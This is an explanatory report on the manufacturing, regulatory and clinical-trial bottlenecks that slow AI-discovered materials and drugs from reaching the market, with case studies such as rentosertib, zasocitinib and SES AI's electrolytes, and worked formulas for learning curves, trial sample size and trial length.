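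The chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Team Group benefits when buyers order early, so this forecast may be somewhat pessimistic. But new factories do take years to build, and their owners risk opening them just as demand falls, which Howell (2026) also warns could lead to overcapacity in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

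A small company designing a device in this market should secure a supply of memory chips before it finishes the board, and choose a layout that accepts chips from more than one maker. Fast layout software also helps if a part becomes unavailable, because an engineer may be able to rearrange the board around a substitute in days instead of months.

### From pilot line to full production

A pilot line is a small version of the factory that uses the same kinds of machine. It makes enough product for customers to test and reveals problems that don't occur in the lab. Even a pilot line takes time to start. Solid Power, a US battery company, is building one to continuously produce its solid electrolyte, the material that carries charge between a battery's electrodes. It planned to test the delivered equipment in the third quarter of 2026, then validate and start the line in the fourth (AutoTechInsight's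 *Solid Power reports a loss of $23.8 million during second quarter 2026*).

Next, in process validation, the engineers show that the process makes good units repeatedly, with ordinary operators and the normal variation in materials. They deliberately run it at the edges of its permitted settings, for instance a few degrees too hot, to check that small errors don't spoil the product. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of units are defective, a company must make about 300 in a row without finding a defect, or about 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1% are.

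The company also has to sign contracts with its suppliers. These set prices and quantities, and should require suppliers to give warning before they change anything, because a new pigment or a different grade of solvent can disrupt a process that has run well for months. A second supplier for each important part costs more to set up but protects the company if the first one fails.

Tooling means the moulds, cutting dies, holders and test equipment made for one product. A steel mould can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and altering it may take weeks, so engineers try to settle the design before ordering the mould. Companies often order tools before they have finished validating the manufacturing process, then repeat part of the validation on the finished tools.

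When production starts, the yield is usually poor. Engineers find the most common fault, fix it, then move on to the next. This can take months, and a company that has promised large deliveries may run out of money first. In November 2013, GT Advanced Technologies agreed to produce sapphire for Apple at a plant in Arizona. It tried to grow crystals of more than 250 kg, much larger than it was used to making, and installed hundreds of furnaces before the process worked reliably. Many of the crystals cracked, and GT filed for bankruptcy in October 2014. Testing a few furnaces for longer would have revealed the problem at far lower cost, though GT would probably have missed Apple's schedule.

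### Why costs fall with output

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a pattern he had found in aeroplane production, in which the labour needed per plane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Many other products have followed similar learning curves, with different percentages. If the first unit costs C₁ and each doubling cuts the cost by a share r, the cost of unit number N is:

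C(N) = C₁ × (1 − r)^(log₂ N)

The exponent, log₂ N, is the number of doublings. If the first unit costs $1,000 and r = 20%, the second costs $800, the fourth $640, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about $107. The cost of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of cumulative production since the 1970s.

At a constant rate of production, each doubling of total output takes longer than the last. A factory that has made 1,000 units and adds 1,000 a month doubles its total in one month, but the next three doublings take two, four and eight months. Costs therefore fall quickly at first and then slowly, unless the company expands production.

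Much of this learning requires production. A fault that affects one unit in 10,000 has a 99% chance of not appearing in 100 prototypes, but a run of 50,000 will contain about five examples. Operators also find quicker ways to work, engineers learn which machine components wear out, and suppliers improve their own processes. AI could help engineers learn more from each unit. If it raised r from 20% to 25%, the 1,024th unit in the example would cost $56 instead of $107, but the manufacturer would still have to make the first 1,023 units.

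The formula summarizes past cases and may not hold for a new product. Part of the fall in cost usually comes from larger factories, cheaper materials and continuing research, so a company that only makes more units may not get all of it. Prices can also rise while production costs fall, as the memory shortage shows.

### Showing that every batch of a medicine is the same

The results of a clinical trial apply to the product the patients received, so a drug company has to show that every later batch is the same in all the ways that matter. Regulators call this evidence chemistry, manufacturing and controls (CMC). It identifies the active substance and its impurities, describes each step of the process with its permitted temperatures and times, and lists the tests each batch must pass. Regulators ask for less of it before a first small trial than before sales.

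The cooling problem described earlier shows why CMC takes so much work. If a larger vessel runs hotter, it may produce an impurity that was absent from the small batches. For most conventional drugs, international guidelines tell companies to identify any impurity above about 0.1%. If the new impurity exceeds the safety limit, the company has to remove it or test whether it is harmful.

Companies must also show how long the medicine keeps. Under the guidelines, a company normally needs at least 12 months of storage data on three batches when it applies to sell a new drug. It can add six months of data from storage at 40 °C, which speeds up decay, but this doesn't replace the 12 months of data. Better prediction of shelf life could help the company choose a stable formulation, but it would still have to wait for the storage data. Most companies run these tests during the clinical trials, so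 the wait delays the launch only if they start late or change the formulation.

Biological medicines are harder to reproduce because they are made by living cells, which respond to their surroundings. Genzyme made Myozyme, an enzyme for the inherited muscle disorder Pompe disease, in 160-litre tanks. When it moved to 2,000-litre tanks, the sugars attached to the enzyme changed. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that the enzyme from the larger tanks was a different product and needed its own approval. The FDA approved it in 2010 as Lumizyme. For a medicine like this, a company may save time by developing the large-scale process before its main trial, though it risks spending the money on a drug that fails.

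A manufacturing process can fail even after many good batches. Abbott had made about 240 batches of capsules of its HIV drug ritonavir when, in 1998, the drug began to crystallize in a different form that dissolved poorly. The molecule hadn't changed, but the capsules no longer passed their tests, and Abbott had to stop selling them until it had a new formulation.

### How far AI-proposed materials have got

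New materials generally take 10 to 20 years to go from first research to first use, about as long as battery materials, according to the White House document that launched the US Materials Genome Initiative in 2011. Perovskite solar cells fit that range, since researchers in Japan reported the first one in 2009 and Oxford PV announced its first commercial sale of panels in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence in Scalable Materials Synthesis and Manufacturing* (2025), a review of AI methods for production, identifies the move from laboratory synthesis to industrial manufacturing as the main bottleneck now that AI has sped up discovery.

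Neodymium magnets went into production much faster. Sumitomo in Japan and General Motors in the United States announced them in the early 1980s, and both were producing them within a few years. Sumitomo could press and bake the powder much as manufacturers already did for an older type of magnet. Materials that existing factories can make with little change are probably the best prospects for a fast launch.

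The electrolytes of SES AI, a battery company in Massachusetts, can be made with existing processes. Most battery electrolytes are liquid mixtures of solvents, salts and additives, so a chemical plant can often switch to a new recipe without new buildings. In 2025 the company launched Molecular Universe, its AI platform for finding such recipes. One result, SES-S8.62, is for drone batteries with a lot of silicon in the negative electrode. Silicon holds more lithium than the usual graphite, but it swells during charging and damages the protective film that the electrolyte forms on it. SES AI claims that the new recipe makes these batteries last longer and handle faster charging or discharging, but gives no numbers (*Introducing Six AI-Discovered Material Breakthroughs Across Multiple Applications*).

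By about six months after the launch, SES AI had announced an electrolyte for this kind of battery and signed a preliminary agreement for a joint venture with Hisun, a Texas company that makes electrolytes under contract. By March 2026 more than 40 customers were testing SES-S8.62 or one of five other AI-discovered materials, and SES AI still expected to begin commercial-scale production. The 150,000 tons a year that SES AI mentions is Hisun's total capacity, not the volume of orders for the new recipes. SES AI's website describes all six materials as ready for mass production. That may be true of the recipes, but customers still testing a material have not yet committed to buying it in bulk. In mid-2026 management expected materials to make up a growing share of revenue in the second half of the year, according to Quartr's *SES AI (SES) Q2 2026 earnings summary*.

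Reaching customers' laboratories within a year is fast for a battery material, but it doesn't yet show that the whole path has become shorter. Ageing tests come next, and a change of electrolyte can affect every other part of a battery. SES AI's own factory in South Korea, which it is converting from car batteries to drone batteries, could be the first user. In September 2026 the plant received ISO 9001 certification, which covers quality management, not battery performance. According to its *Letter to Our Shareholders Q2 2026*, SES AI aims to make a million cells a year there and is already looking for more capacity elsewhere.

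Other AI-proposed materials seem to be further from production. In June 2024 the London company Materials Nexus announced MagNex, a magnet without rare-earth elements, after its software had analysed more than 100 million possible compositions (The Next Web's *UK startup uses AI to discover new rare earth-free magnet for EVs*). Development took three months. Materials Nexus says the ingredients cost 20% as much as those for rare-earth magnets (*AI helps quickly develop rare earth-free permanent magnet*), but ingredients are only part of the cost of a finished magnet. The University of Sheffield's *Collaboration rapidly develops rare-earth-free materials* describes further work with the company, but scaling up the most promising composition was still only planned. Orbital Materials arranged a pilot of its AI-designed carbon-capture material at a British data centre (Semafor's *Data center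 in UK becomes proving ground for new carbon capture technology*).

### What AI does in factories

Factories already use AI to adjust processes, spot faults and plan work. *Checking In on the AI Revolution* (2026), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists uses from predicting when a machine needs maintenance to helping run a whole plant. Most published measurements of these systems come from the companies that sell or use them, and tend to cover established products.

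Process-control software reads sensors and adjusts valves, heaters and pumps. Conventional controllers work well when each setting mainly affects one measurement, and less well when each affects many. In 2022 the Japanese company Yokogawa let an AI controller run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Operators had previously adjusted that part by hand. The plant's owner adopted the system the next year, and the companies reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. In 2025 Yokogawa and Saudi Aramco reported savings of 10% to 15% in steam and solvent at a gas plant. Such savings make an existing plant cheaper to run, but they are little evidence of how soon a new product could reach the market.

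Fault detection uses cameras or sensors to find units that differ from good ones. Its value depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose a line makes 10,000 units a day, ten of them defective, and the software catches nine but also flags 1% of the good units. It will flag about 109 units, of which about 100 are good. The system works well if a person or a second machine can recheck the flagged units cheaply, but if the factory throws them all away, it loses about 100 good units a day.

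Scheduling software assigns each machine its next job. In a paint factory, for example, running pale colours before dark ones reduces the cleaning between batches. Better scheduling means more batches are finished each week, but it can't make the paint dry faster, and it adds little output if one machine is already busy all the time.

A 2025 study of US Census Bureau data by Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that US manufacturers that adopted AI generally became less productive at first, and older firms lost the most. Among firms that survived, early adopters later grew faster. The data end in 2021, before the current AI models, so today's gains may well be larger. But the early losses came partly from reorganising work around the new tools, which firms still have to do.

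Many factory AI projects never get past a trial. ACerS Bulletin's *Why most AI manufacturing projects fail and how to fix it* blames poor planning for promising pilots that never scale. US manufacturers interviewed for CUNY's *Silicon Valley sees America's factories as AI's next proving ground* (2026) were generally hopeful about productivity but doubted the more extreme predictions. Software that controls a process or detects faults usually learns from past production, so it has little to learn from when a product is new. Engineers can start with data from similar products or a simulation, but the software becomes much more useful once the pilot line is running.

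## Testing medicines in people

Once a company can make a drug reliably, it runs clinical trials to find out whether the drug is safe and whether it works. Many drugs that cure mice do nothing for people, and some do harm. The trials usually have three phases, each with more people than the last, and take up most of the time between a research result and a medicine. The median time in clinical development reached ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers.

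### Before the first dose

The company first has to show that it is reasonable to give the drug to anyone. It usually tests rising doses in two species, such as rats and dogs, to learn which organs the drug harms and at what dose. It also tests whether the drug damages DNA or disturbs the heart's rhythm. The animals generally have to take the drug for as long as the people will, up to about nine months, so a company planning a year-long trial must start its long animal studies well ahead. Completing the first round of animal tests and making clean enough batches of the drug often takes about a year.

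Researchers use the animal results to set the first human dose. Suppose rats show no harm at 50 mg per kilogram of body weight. Small animals clear most drugs faster than people do, so US guidance is to divide a rat dose by about six, which gives about 8 mg per kilogram, and then by at least ten for safety. A 60 kg volunteer would start on just under 50 mg in total.

In the United States the company sends this evidence to the FDA in an investigational new drug application, or IND, and may begin the trial if the agency doesn't object within 30 days. An independent ethics board must also approve the plan and the consent form. These checks don't remove all the risk. In 2006 six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that had not harmed monkeys at 500 times the dose. They got it within minutes of one another, and all six were soon in intensive care. Researchers testing a risky new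 drug now usually give it to one person and wait before treating the next.

### The three phases

Phase 1 trials test safety and dose, mostly in healthy volunteers, although cancer drugs are usually tested in patients instead. Small groups take rising doses, and a committee reviews the results before each increase. Blood samples show how fast the body absorbs and removes the drug.

In Phase 2, researchers look for signs of benefit in patients and choose a dose. Companies often split this phase into Phase 2a, a small first test, and Phase 2b, a larger comparison of doses. Phase 3 trials test whether the benefit is real. They also reveal less common side effects.

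In most Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, a computer assigns patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison, which may be an existing treatment or a placebo (a dummy pill or injection). Ideally, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment. Any difference between the groups at the end should then come from the drug or from chance.

| Phase | People | Duration | Share of programmes that moved on, 2014–23 |
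|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47.3% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28.0% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55.0% |

The sizes and durations come from the FDA and are reproduced in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The success rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), an analysis of 10,954 programmes by the data company Citeline. Regulators approved 91.8% of the applications that followed Phase 3. At these rates, of 1,000 programmes that enter Phase 1, about 473 reach Phase 2, 132 reach Phase 3, 73 reach a regulator and 67 win approval.

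Even the longest durations in the table add up to less than seven years. Gaps between trials take up much of the rest of the ten years. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Some companies also have to run several trials in one phase.

### Why published success rates differ

Chancellor's overall rate is 6.7%, but other careful studies found rates about twice as high. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) found about 14%, using data on more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) also found about 14%, for large companies between 2006 and 2022.

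Much of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers count. Chancellor counts programmes, each of which is one drug for one disease, so a drug that is tested against five cancers and approved for one counts as one success in five. Schuhmacher and colleagues look for a drug's first approval, so the same drug counts as one success in one. Wong and colleagues also filled in phases missing from the records, reasoning that a drug in Phase 3 must have got through Phase 2. A rate per programme is more useful to an investor in a single trial, while a rate per drug is more useful to someone who wants to know how many new molecules will reach the market.

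Pass rates have also changed over time. Chancellor found that more than 75% of programmes passed Phase 1 in 2006–08, but fewer than 40% did in 2021–23. Companies increasingly include patients in Phase 1, look for early signs of benefit and stop weak candidates before the expensive trials, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that drugs have become more dangerous. A lower Phase 1 pass rate can be good news if the remaining drugs do better later, but so far Phase 2 and Phase 3 pass rates have also declined.

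The type of disease makes a bigger difference than either. In Chancellor's data, 19.1% of programmes for blood disorders went from Phase 1 to approval and 17.0% of those for skin diseases, but only 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for lung diseases.

### What sets a trial's length

Before a trial can start, ethics boards have to approve it and the company has to open sites, the hospitals and clinics that will treat the patients. Each site needs a contract, trained staff and a supply of the drug, which typically takes months. The sites then recruit patients, treat them, follow them for a while afterwards and send in their data for analysis. Roughly:

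trial length = start-up + patients ÷ (sites × patients per site per month) + treatment + follow-up + analysis

Recruiting patients is often the slowest part of a trial, because only some patients have the right form of the disease, live near a site and are willing to risk getting a placebo. IQVIA lists recruitment among the main things that slow drug development.

Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, took 14 months to test a 12-week course of rentosertib, its pill for lung scarring. Each patient took the pill or a placebo. Insilico's researchers write in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* that 22 sites enrolled 71 patients in nine months from June 2023, or about one patient per site every three months. The last patient finished in August 2024, and the researchers regard that pace as good.

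More sites speed up recruitment, but each one costs money to open and may enroll few patients. Faster recruitment does not shorten the treatment period. If a company wants to show that a drug slows a disease over a year, the last patient to join still has to take it for a year.

### How many people a trial needs

The number of patients depends mainly on how large the drug's effect is compared with the natural variation between patients. For a trial with two equal groups, a good approximation is:

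people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The standard deviation measures how much results vary between patients, and the difference is the gap between the groups' averages that the trial should be able to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% if the drug does nothing, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

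If a drug improves the average result by 0.3 standard deviations, the company needs 15.7 ÷ 0.3², or about 175 people per group. A drug twice as effective needs only 44 per group, because the difference is squared. At 20 recruits a month, enrolling both groups takes 17 or 18 months for the first drug and between four and five for the second. A better drug can therefore shorten its trial by about 13 months without any change to how trials work. This is probably the most direct way better discovery could speed up testing.

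A company can shrink its trials only so far. It has to choose the size of a trial before it knows the drug's effect, and if it overestimates the effect, the trial may be too small to detect a real benefit. It also needs enough people to find side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, about 3,000 people must take the drug. International guidelines recommend testing a drug meant for long-term use in about 1,500 people in total, including at least 100 who have taken it for a year. A company with an excellent drug for a common disease may therefore need more people to check its safety than to show that it works.

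### Rentosertib from target to Phase 3

Rentosertib is the best-documented case of a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of untreated patients die within two or three years. The two main drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the decline but don't reverse it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found it. One program combined data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers and grant applications, then ranked proteins as possible targets. TNIK, a protein that helps switch on scarring, ranked first. Researchers knew of its links to the processes behind scarring but had not studied it as a target in IPF. A second program designed molecules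 to fit a pocket in TNIK. The first ones bound well, but liver enzymes broke them down too quickly and they hardly dissolved in water, so the chemists fixed these problems in further rounds of design. Going from target to candidate took about 18 months, while Insilico estimates that other companies take two and a half to four years.

The main Phase 1 study enrolled 78 healthy people, and a separate study in China gave similar results. The 71-patient trial described above was the Phase 2a. It compared three dosing schedules with placebo in groups of 17 or 18 patients. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks it had risen by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day, and fallen by an average of 20.3 mL on placebo. The 95% confidence intervals,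 the ranges that plausibly contain the true averages, were 10.9 to 185.9 mL for that dose and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo.

The difference of 119 mL is very large, given that nintedanib's Phase 3 trials found a benefit of roughly 110 mL over a whole year. But combining the two intervals gives a range of about −10 to +245 mL for the difference, which barely includes zero, so chance could explain it. The intervals also imply a standard deviation of around 180 mL, for which the formula gives about 37 patients per group for a difference this size, twice as many as Insilico had. Small trials with impressive results often overstate the effect, partly because companies tend to continue with the drugs and doses whose results were inflated by chance.

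Side effects are the other reason for caution. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports serious adverse events in seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg, the highest single dose, against three of the 17 on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The numbers are again small enough for chance to explain the difference, but 60 mg is also the dose that appeared to work.

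Such results can mislead, as they did with an earlier IPF drug, ziritaxestat. In a 12-week Phase 2a trial of 23 patients, lung capacity rose by 8 mL on the drug and fell by 87 mL on placebo. Maher (2023) then reported two large trials in which the drug did not slow the decline in lung capacity over 52 weeks. Toby Maher, who led those trials, is nonetheless hopeful about Insilico's approach to finding targets.

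Insilico decided to skip Phase 2b and go straight to Phase 3 in China (Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*). This may save a year or more, but it means basing a large trial on 12 weeks of data from 18 patients at the highest single dose. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists a separate US Phase 2a trial with 60 patients, which should help show whether the first result can be replicated.

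The first patient in the Phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026. The trial will compare rentosertib with placebo over 52 weeks in about 320 patients (Insilico Medicine, 2026). If the company splits them equally, 160 per group is enough to detect a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations. With the variation in lung capacity seen in Phase 2a, that would be 57 mL, about half the Phase 2a result. Lung capacity probably varies more over a year than over 12 weeks, so the smallest detectable difference is likely to be larger.

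The US trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, which roughly matches the formula for a trial's length. If each of the 47 centres recruits as fast as those in Phase 2a did, enrolment will take 19 months and the last patient will finish a year later, in about April 2029. The other six months allow for centres that open late or recruit slowly.

| Stage of rentosertib's development | Approximate length |
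|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the molecule | 18 months |
| Animal tests and preparation for human trials | 12 months |
| Phase 1 and preparation for Phase 2a | 16 months |
| Phase 2a | 14 months |
| Analysis, planning and funding before Phase 3 | 25 months |
| Phase 3, to the expected main results | 37 months |

The total is about ten years, of which AI-led discovery took a year and a half. The 25-month gap when no patient in China was taking rentosertib in a Phase 2 or Phase 3 trial was longer than discovery. By Insilico's comparison, quick discovery saved between 12 and 30 months, so this gap may have cancelled out most or all of that saving. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3, if all goes well. The main results are due after 37 months, so only the upper end of that range looks realistic.

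### Zasocitinib and GB-0895

No drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked its tracker, on 18 November 2026. The nearest precedent is baricitinib, an existing arthritis pill that BenevolentAI's software helped its researchers identify in early 2020 as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The FDA approved that use in 2022. Approval could come this quickly because doctors already knew a good deal about the drug's safety.

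The first new molecule may be zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the US company Nimbus discovered and the Japanese company Takeda bought for $4 billion or more. It blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on inflammatory signals. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA is due to decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026)).

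A version of the sample-size formula works for yes-or-no results like these:

people per group ≈ 8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who do well in the two groups. If these are 70% and 12%, the formula gives about eight people per group. Takeda tested the drug in hundreds of people, because a trial with eight per group would provide almost no evidence about side effects or how long the benefit lasts.

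Takeda also compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb that blocks the same protein. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*). This result could help Takeda sell zasocitinib (Gardner (2026), in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The formula gives about 55 people per group for a difference of this size, seven times as many as for the comparison with placebo. As treatments improve, each new drug must beat a better rival, so larger trials will use up some of the time that better drugs save.

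Even its inventors dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus used physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the target was already well known. AIAIAI.FYI quotes Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, as rejecting the phrase "first AI-approved drug" because the compound dates from 2020. An approval would show that computer-aided design can produce a very good molecule, but it would be little evidence of whether AI can find new targets or of what the much more capable models of 2026 can do.

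Zasocitinib will have taken about seven years from identification to the FDA's decision, which is quick. This is partly because doctors can see within 16 weeks whether a psoriasis patient's skin has cleared, while Insilico has to follow its patients for a year.

GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, is a slower case. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, says it used AI to make the antibody bind very tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months. The antibody blocks TSLP, a protein that an approved asthma drug already targets. The company is running two Phase 3 trials and plans to enroll 786 people in each. The first patient received a dose in January 2026, but the company doesn't expect to finish enrolling until the first half of 2028. The main results are due in late 2028 or early 2029, according to the trial registry. Asthma trials need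 many patients because they usually count severe attacks, and most patients have only a few a year.

### AI candidates that failed

Several AI-discovered drugs have failed, at different stages of testing. In 2020, Sumitomo and the British company Exscientia announced DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. Sumitomo dropped it after Phase 1. BenevolentAI's eczema cream BEN-2293 was safe in a Phase 2a trial in 2023 but relieved itching and inflammation no better than placebo.

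Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635, its drug candidate for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the drug never got beyond an early-stage trial. Many conventional drugs for ALS have also failed, so this failure alone is weak evidence against using AI to find drugs.

Recursion's software picked out an existing compound, REC-994, as a treatment for a disorder in which blood vessels in the brain form abnormal clusters. After a year of treatment, brain scans from a Phase 2 trial suggested that the clusters might be shrinking at the higher dose. The trend disappeared with longer follow-up, and Recursion stopped the programme in 2025.

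### Do AI-discovered drugs pass more often?

The claim that AI-discovered drugs do better in trials goes back to a 2024 analysis by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, most of them at Boston Consulting Group. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1, or 88%, well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, only four of ten had succeeded. Because these samples are so small, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97% in Phase 1 and from 12% to 74% in Phase 2.

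Newer reports add less evidence than they seem to. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites success rates from PitchBook, a financial data company, of 80% to 90% in Phase 1 and 40% in Phase 2, with only ten completed trials. These figures match the 2024 analysis so closely that they may describe many of the same drugs.

The best recent count comes from the IQVIA Institute, which checked that each programme involved AI and compared small companies' AI programmes with other programmes from companies of similar size. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a Phase 1 success rate of 75% for the AI programmes over the latest three years, substantially higher than for the comparison group. Phase 2 success rates were about the same in both groups, and too few AI programmes had finished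 Phase 3 to compare. Roland describes the sample as relatively small. Success rates for the industry as a whole had not changed from the year before.

If 75% of programmes passed Phase 1 instead of 47.3%, and Chancellor's other rates stayed the same, 10.6% would reach the market instead of 6.7%. Companies would need to start about a third fewer programmes for each approved drug, but would save less than a third of the cost because Phase 1 trials are the cheapest.

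But passing Phase 1 is weak evidence that a drug works, since even a sugar pill would easily pass a safety trial in healthy volunteers. Whether a drug advances to Phase 2 is also partly a business decision. A small company with one or two drugs has strong reasons to continue with a mediocre one, while a large company may drop a safe drug because the market looks too small. IQVIA's comparison with companies of similar size accounts for some of this, but not for differences in the diseases or types of drug the companies chose.

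The way AI has been used could plausibly explain why AI-developed drugs have done better in Phase 1 but no better in Phase 2. According to Roland, the largest group of AI programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. Software can help chemists find a molecule that the body absorbs well and that doesn't interfere with other proteins, and these are largely the properties that matter in Phase 1. Drugs often fail in Phase 2 because blocking their target doesn't improve the disease, and a better-designed molecule won't fix that. Using AI to choose better targets might, but fewer programmes have tried this, so there is less evidence.

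Phase 2 is also where an improvement would matter most. Doubling its 28% success rate would double the number of approvals from the same number of candidates. It will take a while to know whether AI is achieving anything like this. Even if AI-discovered drugs truly succeeded 40% of the time, more than 100 of them would have to complete Phase 2 before anyone could reliably distinguish that rate from the industry's 28%.

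## Ways to shorten or replace human trials

A company can shorten human testing by starting sooner, recruiting faster, using fewer patients, measuring a result that appears earlier, or replacing people with animals, cells or simulations. These methods range from starting sooner, which leaves the trial unchanged, to replacing people, which could eliminate it. The more of the trial a method removes, the more evidence the company needs that the results will still be correct.

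### Starting sooner

An IND, the US application to begin human testing, has three main parts: safety data from animal and laboratory studies, manufacturing data, and the trial plan, or protocol. The FDA's 30-day review is about as long as the equivalent reviews in China and Australia, and the long waits come before and after the review.

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) launched reforms to shorten human trials. According to its roadmap, *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a company takes an average of 380 days from asking the FDA for a preliminary meeting to submitting its application to begin human trials (IND). Ethics approval and hospital contracts can then add up to 13 months. China makes companies commit to starting trials within 12 weeks of applying, and trials in Australia can start within 70 days of the final protocol.

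FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) reports that Phase 1 trials may take up to two years to complete in the United States, compared with nine months in China. But the two figures may not cover the same steps. Nguyen, in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*, counts the two years from the preliminary meeting to the start of the trial. The HHS figures support that reading, since they add up to as much as 26 months before the first patient joins. HHS also notes that China's fast, flexible route for gene and cell therapies involves trade-offs in oversight and quality control.

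Some of the delay before an IND comes from companies collecting data they don't need yet. Some submit more than six months of stability data, for example, although the FDA only wants enough to cover the length of the trial. Others describe a commercial manufacturing process for a drug that may never reach Phase 2. The FDA (2026) has published clearer manufacturing requirements, and estimates that companies that exceed the Phase 1 requirements can save 6 to 12 months by doing only what is required.

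The FDA is also running an Expedited IND pilot, which pairs each company with a research institution that advises it on the application. Companies normally get one preliminary meeting, but in the pilot the FDA comments on each part of the application as it becomes ready. The ethics board and hospitals also start their work before the FDA has finished. Wicks (2026) points out in *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that the 30-day review stays the same and some of the biggest time savings may come from the ethics reviews and contracts. The FDA (2026) accepted applications to the pilot until 30 October and aims to choose participants by 18 December, so there are no results yet.

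The FDA expects companies to pay these institutions directly once the pilot ends, which would give the institutions a reason to please the companies they advise. MRCT Center's *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026) supports the goal but warns of conflicts of interest, extra cost and complexity. The FDA keeps the power to stop a trial, which limits the danger to volunteers.

Critics also argue that companies cause many of the delays themselves. *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, who says that "regulatory speed does not necessarily equate to scientific success". Beca thinks companies often design their trials badly. QuantHealth sells AI for clinical trials, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but evidence from HHS is consistent with it. An HHS study found that 45% of protocol amendments,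 the changes companies make to a trial's plan, were at least partly avoidable.

Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) puts more of the blame on regulation. The law firm argues that no amount of AI efficiency within the FDA's existing framework can close the gap with other countries. This argument is only partly convincing, because much of the delay occurs in companies, ethics boards and hospital contract offices, where AI could help with the paperwork. Even saving a full year would be modest compared with the ten years clinical development typically takes. The larger benefit may be that companies learn sooner which drugs to drop.

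### Recruiting patients faster

To find patients for a trial, hospital staff read medical records and check them against criteria such as age, diagnosis and past treatments. A language model can do much of this reading. It extracts the relevant passages from a patient's notes, assesses whether the patient meets each criterion and passes likely matches to a person to check.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, published in 2025. Researchers took 4,476 patients whose coded records suggested that they might qualify for a heart failure study, and assigned half to ordinary screening and half to screening with an AI tool. Over the same period, staff using the tool confirmed 458 patients as eligible and enrolled 35, while staff without it confirmed 284 and enrolled 19.

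The tool therefore nearly doubled enrolment, though so few people joined that the true gain could be much smaller or larger. It found candidates faster, but only about 7% of eligible patients joined in both groups. A trial that has already approached every suitable patient, as can happen with a rare disease, would therefore gain little from it.

If AI matching worked just as well for rentosertib, the lung drug described in the previous section, recruitment for its Phase 2a trial would have taken about five months instead of nine. Phase 3 recruitment would take about ten months instead of the expected 19, but the 52 weeks of treatment would not change.

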